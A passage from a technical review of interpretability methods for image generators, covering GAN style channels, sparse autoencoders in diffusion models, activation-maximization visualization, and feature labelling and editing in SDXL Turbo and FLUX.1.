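*StyleSpace Analysis* compared single style channels with GANSpace and with InterFaceGAN, which learns a direction from about 20,000 labelled examples. The researchers used each method to change a face's apparent gender, gray hair or lipstick until a classifier's score for that attribute changed by a set amount. They then measured the average change in the scores for other attributes.

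Changing a single channel caused the smallest side effects for all three attributes, at every strength tested. GANSpace's gray-hair direction also aged the face, and InterFaceGAN's lipstick direction sometimes made the face look like a different person.

This is good evidence for single channels, but only for attributes that a single channel can control, as is the case for all three here. It also doesn't show that single channels are better than combinations of channels. Changing one channel is a direction in which all the other channels stay fixed, so the best direction across all the style channels must do at least as well. GANSpace and InterFaceGAN searched the 512 numbers of $w$ instead, and changing any of those affects many style channels.

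Larger properties seem to need more than one unit. Hardly any of the channels with local effects were in StyleGAN's early layers, which Härkönen and colleagues used to rotate a head. For objects in scenes, Bau and colleagues needed sets of 20 units, and even these left nearly half of the tree pixels in place. In *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models* (2018), Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues also worked with groups, which they found by changing a generator's internal variables and observing the pictures. None of these studies compared a direction with a set of units for removing the same object, so it is unclear which would remove trees more cleanly.

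## Units and sparse features in diffusion models

A diffusion model uses the same units at every denoising step, but a unit can respond to different things at different steps, and changing it can have different effects.

### One network at many noise levels

Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, synthesized images for single channels (units) in one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The model has 1,000 time-steps, numbered so that the image is nearly clean at step 1 and nearly pure noise at step 1,000. For channel 1214, the synthesized images showed butterfly-like shapes at step 1. At steps 181 and 401, where the channel was also often active, they were noise that varied with the random seed, so any description of this channel has to specify the step.

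An edit's effect also depends on when it is applied. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) added a tiger-like texture to a pirate's face during different parts of a 25-step run. The edit changed the picture greatly when it started at the first step and kept more of the original when it started later.

Polysemantic units are also a problem in diffusion models. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) gives two possible causes. A network may represent a concept with a combination of channels, so no single channel corresponds to it. Or it may represent more concepts than it has channels, so some concepts have to share channels, which researchers call superposition.

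Superposition is possible because a layer has room for many directions that are almost at right angles. Surkov and colleagues cite a mathematical result that a space of $d$ dimensions has room for at least $e^{d\epsilon^2/8}$ directions of length 1 in which no two have a dot product above $\epsilon$. The layers they studied have 1,280 dimensions at each position, so with $\epsilon = 0.3$ the minimum is about 1.8 million directions. Concepts along these directions interfere with each other slightly, but this does little harm if only a few are present at once.

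### How a sparse autoencoder re-expresses a layer

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions. It is a small extra network that researchers train on the activations of one layer, leaving the generator's own weights fixed. Let $h$ be the layer's activations at one position. An encoder turns $h$ into a longer list $s$ that is mostly zeros, and a decoder rebuilds the activations from it. In the version that Surkov and colleagues used,

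$$s = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathrm{TopK}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b)+c\right)\right), \qquad h' = W_{\text{dec}}\,s + b$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and $b$ and $c$ are learned offsets. Each number in $s$ is the activation of one sparse feature. The matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the feature's direction, which lists how much the feature adds to each unit in the layer.

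Ideally, training would minimize

$$\lVert h - h'\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert s\rVert_0$$

where $\lVert s\rVert_0$ counts the features in use. A count has no useful gradient, so many versions penalize the sum of the feature activations instead. TopK makes the penalty unnecessary by fixing the maximum count in advance. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a variant that keeps the largest values across a whole batch, so a complicated position can use more features than a plain one.

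Suppose a layer has only two units but represents fur, wheels and sky, with the directions (0.8, 0.6), (0.8, −0.6) and (−1, 0). Fur of strength 5 gives the activations (4, 3), and wheels of strength 5 give (4, −3). The first unit outputs 4 in both cases, so it looks polysemantic. An encoder that takes the dot product of (4, 3) with each direction gets 5 for fur, 1.4 for wheels and −4 for sky. With $k = 1$, it keeps only the largest value, which is fur, and the decoder rebuilds (4, 3) exactly.

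An autoencoder can reconstruct activations accurately without learning a useful set of features. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 150 autoencoders on two diffusion transformers, which use a transformer to remove noise. One autoencoder reproduced 99.97% of the variance in the activations but used only 1.5% of its features. A few directions can account for nearly all the variance in a layer, so an autoencoder can score well by representing only those.

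Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, ran into the same problem with FLUX.1, a diffusion transformer with 12 billion weights. More than 99% of their features were dead, meaning they hardly ever became active. Rescaling the activations so that every direction had the same variance cut the share of dead features to under 30%.

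### Latent visualization by optimization

Szokalski and Modrzejewski adapted activation maximization to diffusion models under the name latent visualization by optimization. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5, fine-tuned on pictures of subjects such as cats, towers and waterfalls in various artistic styles. They took their autoencoder from *SAeUron* (2025), a method for removing concepts from a diffusion model. For one feature, the procedure goes as follows:

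1. Run the model on its training set and record the 20 most active features at every time-step. Choose up to three steps, at least 100 apart, at which the feature appears in this list most often.
2. Make a start image by steering, which means adding the feature's direction to the layer's activations while the model generates a picture.
3. Encode the start image as a grid $z$ in the model's compressed space.
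4. Run $z$ through the denoising network at the chosen time-step, read the feature's activation, and use a backward pass to change $z$ so that the activation rises. Repeat 100 times.
5. Decode $z$ into a picture.

Searching the compressed grid instead of the pixels makes each round about ten times faster. For a single channel, the program skips the autoencoder and maximizes the channel's own activation.

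In step 2, the layer's activations $F_t$ at time-step $t$ become

$$F_t + \gamma\, m_t\, d$$

where $d$ is the feature's direction, $m_t$ its highest activation on the training set at that step, and $\gamma$ the strength. The best strength was 50 for channels and 500 for sparse features. The start image turned out to be essential. When the researchers began from random noise instead, all six channels and all six features they tested gave nothing but noise.

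Step 4 raises a difficulty that classifiers don't have. At time-step 400, for example, the network was trained on partly noisy images, but $z$ is clean. The program can therefore add fresh noise to $z$ in every round, using the same formula as in training. Surprisingly, the noise made little overall difference. Of the 12 channels and features, it improved the pictures for three, worsened them for three, and had no clear effect on six. Szokalski and Modrzejewski ran every later search both ways and kept the better-looking result. Some of their pictures may therefore show how a feature responds to an input that the model would never receive at that step.

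The search also needs penalties, because the decoder has rarely processed grid values outside the range from −3 to 3 and turns them into garish, overexposed colours. One penalty acts on values outside the range, and the other keeps the average of the grid near 0 and its standard deviation near 1:

$$R_{\text{range}} = \mathrm{mean}\left(\max(|z|-3,\,0)^2\right), \qquad R_{\text{moment}} = |\mathrm{mean}(z)| + \left|\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(z)}-1\right|$$

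In the range penalty, a value of 5 adds (5 − 3)² = 4 to the average, and a value of 2 adds nothing. The researchers combined these penalties with older techniques such as jitter and weakening the fine detail in the gradient. Searches on channels worked best with some blurring and a total-variation penalty, while searches on sparse features worked best with the moment penalty and without blurring or the total-variation penalty.

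### A channel and two sparse features

The researchers compared each optimized picture with the dataset images that activated the channel or feature most, and with the pictures that steering produced:

| | Optimized picture | Dataset images | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 25 | Eyes, noses, paws, feathers and fur mixed together | Dogs, cats and bears | Nothing recognizable |
| Sparse feature 9984 | Coloured strokes from top left to bottom right | Varied subjects arranged along the same diagonal | Plain grey-beige strokes |
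| Sparse feature 10331 | A human figure at two of three time-steps | Human figures in various styles | Mostly plain grey-blue |

Feature 9984 is the best argument for the method. Its dataset images have no object or texture in common, and a person looking through them could easily miss the diagonal they share. The optimized pictures showed the diagonal at every chosen time-step and with different random seeds. Steering did not help because it shows the effect of a strong feature later in the network, which need not resemble what activates the feature.

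The search activated feature 10331 most strongly (6.7) at step 621, even though this was the step, of those chosen, where the feature was least often among the most active. At step 121, the activation reached only 1.8 and the picture looked much like the start image. How often a feature is active therefore doesn't reliably predict how strongly a search can activate it.

Szokalski and Modrzejewski call channel 25 polysemantic, but it could be an animal channel whose optimized pictures are muddled. All its dataset images show animals, which would make it a single-concept unit by the standard applied to Yosinski's face unit. They attribute the muddle to the search finding unnatural peaks, since the activation reached 14.3 when the normal range is 3 to 5. But feature 9984 produced a clear picture with a similar excess, reaching 10.6 against a normal maximum of 3 to 4.

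They also argue that any difference between the two kinds of picture must come from the autoencoder, because both come from the same layer. This argument requires the searches to be otherwise identical, but the researchers tuned the steering strength and the penalties separately for channels and for features. Using each method's best settings is a fair way to compare what the two can achieve, but it leaves some doubt about whether the autoencoder caused the difference.

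The researchers did all their tuning on the first 30 channels and the first 30 features of a single layer, and judged every result by eye. With weak settings, feature 14 produced a muddy texture like a crowd. With stronger random shifts and rotations and the moment penalty, it produced cables, which also appear in its dataset images. The researchers suggest that these settings helped the search escape a poor local maximum. They may be right, but if they chose the settings partly because the results matched the dataset images, that match isn't independent evidence that the picture is correct.

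### Labels and edits in SDXL Turbo

Surkov and colleagues studied SDXL Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion XL that makes a picture in one to four steps. They trained autoencoders with 5,120 features on each of four blocks of layers, using activations from 1.5 million prompts. To measure how consistent a feature is, they took ten pictures that activate it strongly and averaged their CLIP similarity. Random pictures scored 0.57, and pictures from a single prompt scored 0.89.

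| Block and its apparent role | Sparse features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| down.2.1, composition | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| mid.0, unclear | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| up.0.0, local detail | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| up.0.1, colour and texture | 0.73 | 0.66 |

Features score higher than neurons in every block, though only slightly higher in the middle block. Some good features may still get low scores. One that responds to diagonal compositions probably would, since its pictures show different things.

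For the composition block, GPT-4o wrote a label for each feature from its pictures, such as "Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses". The researchers then tested the labels in two ways:

- They generated pictures from the 100 prompts closest in meaning to each label. On average, the feature was active somewhere in 60% of them, compared with 6% for random pictures.
- They gave the model an empty prompt, switched off the block's other features and switched on the one with the label. The resulting pictures matched the label with a CLIP score of 0.19. The pictures that had activated the feature most scored 0.21, and random pictures 0.12.

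The second result is good evidence that these features affect the picture as their labels suggest, because GPT-4o did not use the empty-prompt pictures to write the labels. The first result shows that a label is far from a complete description. A feature labelled "eyewear" may stay inactive in many pictures of glasses, although some of the misses could occur because SDXL Turbo did not follow the prompt.

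The researchers also moved features between pictures. They generated two pictures from the same noise with prompts that differed in one respect, such as a bunny and a pig with big eyes. Then they generated the bunny again, subtracting some of its features and adding some of the pig's. Over 296 such pairs in nine categories of edit, editing features brought the picture closer to the new prompt than editing neurons did for the same amount of change. The exception was deleting an object, which sometimes moved the object elsewhere instead.

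A much simpler method, which transfers all the activations in the region without an autoencoder, also worked very well. As the researchers transferred more features, the results approached those of the simpler method. The autoencoder's advantage is therefore finer control, since it lets researchers transfer a few features and leave the rest.

The autoencoders were trained only on one-step generation, but they reproduced most of the variance in a four-step run and in the 20-step base model. The set of active features changed little after the early steps. Researchers may not need a separate list of features for each noise level, at least in these models.

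### Edits in diffusion transformers

For FLUX.1, Shabalin and colleagues had the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash describe each feature from the pictures that activated it most, then decide for each picture whether the description fitted. Sparse features generally scored higher than neurons, but a few neurons that were active on continuous areas with a fixed meaning scored extremely high. So replacing all neurons with sparse features would discard some units that are already easy to interpret.

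Steering FLUX.1 worked only when the prompt suited the feature. An anime-style feature changed the picture for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Subtracting a feature could remove only small details. These edits depend on what the rest of the network is generating, as did the edits that made doors appear on churches but not in the sky.

Xu and colleagues tested single features on 1,000 edits, such as turning a dress red or a table wooden. For each feature, they took the 64 image patches that activated it most and averaged their representations in SigLIP 2, a CLIP-like model. For each edit, they chose the feature whose average was closest to the request and added that feature's direction inside the object's outline at every denoising step.

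Matching "red dress" directly often found a feature for dresses. Subtracting the representation of "dress" from that of "red dress" before matching raised the average gain in the match between the region and the request from 0.022 to 0.031 in one of the models. With the best autoencoder, a single feature achieved 86% of the gain from a reference edit that used the full difference in activations between the original picture and one generated from the new prompt.

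The 86% is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers used SigLIP 2 both to choose the feature and to score the result, and they picked the strength with the highest score for each edit. Edits that matched better didn't reliably preserve the rest of the picture. In one red-dress edit, doubling the strength brought no further gain but nearly doubled the change outside the dress. Xu and colleagues suggest this happens because they choose a feature by what activates it, while the side effects depend on what its direction adds to the layer.

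*DreamReader* (Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit that includes sparse autoencoders, but its example of adding spectacles to people in SDXL Turbo uses a learned change to many units at once. The change worked for only some prompts. For "A photo of Jack Sparrow", editing the late layers added spectacles most successfully but lowered the picture's match to the prompt from 0.32 to 0.25, so the edit probably damaged more of the picture than the area around the eyes.

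In *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) switched off a quarter of the attention heads in the late denoising steps of Qwen-Image. Attention heads are the parallel parts of a layer that pass information between positions. The model's accuracy on a prompt-following test fell by only 1.4 percentage points. This shows which heads the model can do without, but not what any single unit contributes to the image.

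### Whether a sparse feature is still a neuron

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) sets out three conditions for saying that a neuron stands for a concept such as blue. The neuron should be strongly active for blue, stay near zero otherwise, and shift the output towards or away from blue when someone changes it. A sparse feature can also meet these conditions, since they don't depend on being one of the network's original elements. The best features in SDXL Turbo come closer to meeting them than most of its neurons do.

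A claim about a feature, however, is partly a claim about the autoencoder that produced it. A neuron is part of the network, so anyone who downloads the weights can study the same one, but feature 9984 exists only in one particular autoencoder. Training another with a different size or a different $k$ can produce other features, and Xu and colleagues found that subtracting the average activation beforehand could multiply the number of usable features by up to 4.4.

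With ten features per position, Surkov and colleagues' autoencoder for the composition block reproduced 73.7% of the variance. To keep the reconstruction error out of their edits, they added feature directions to the original activations instead of running the model on the reconstructed ones. The variance that the autoencoder's features don't capture could still affect the image.

A sparse feature also differs from a neuron, whose single activation passes directly to the next layer, in having two separate sets of weights. The encoder's weights determine when the feature is active, and the decoder's determine what steering adds. Training ties the two together only as far as reconstructing the activations requires. An optimized picture and a steered picture of the same feature can therefore look very different, so a label based on one needs checking against the other.

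The distinction between units and sparse features disappears in a model whose own units are sparse. In *Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models*, Yun, Belsten and colleagues (2026) built a small diffusion model of this kind and trained it on greyscale photographs of natural scenes. Its denoised image is $\Phi z^*$, where each number in $z^*$ is the activation of one neuron and the matching column of $\Phi$ is the pattern that neuron adds to the image, usually a short edge. The neurons also excite and inhibit one another through learned connections, which helps the model complete broken contours.

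Because the model itself computes with these neurons, there is no reconstruction error and no second network to check. But a large share of them had no direct link to the image and acted only through other neurons. A picture of such a neuron's direct effect on the image would be blank, so researchers have to study its connections.
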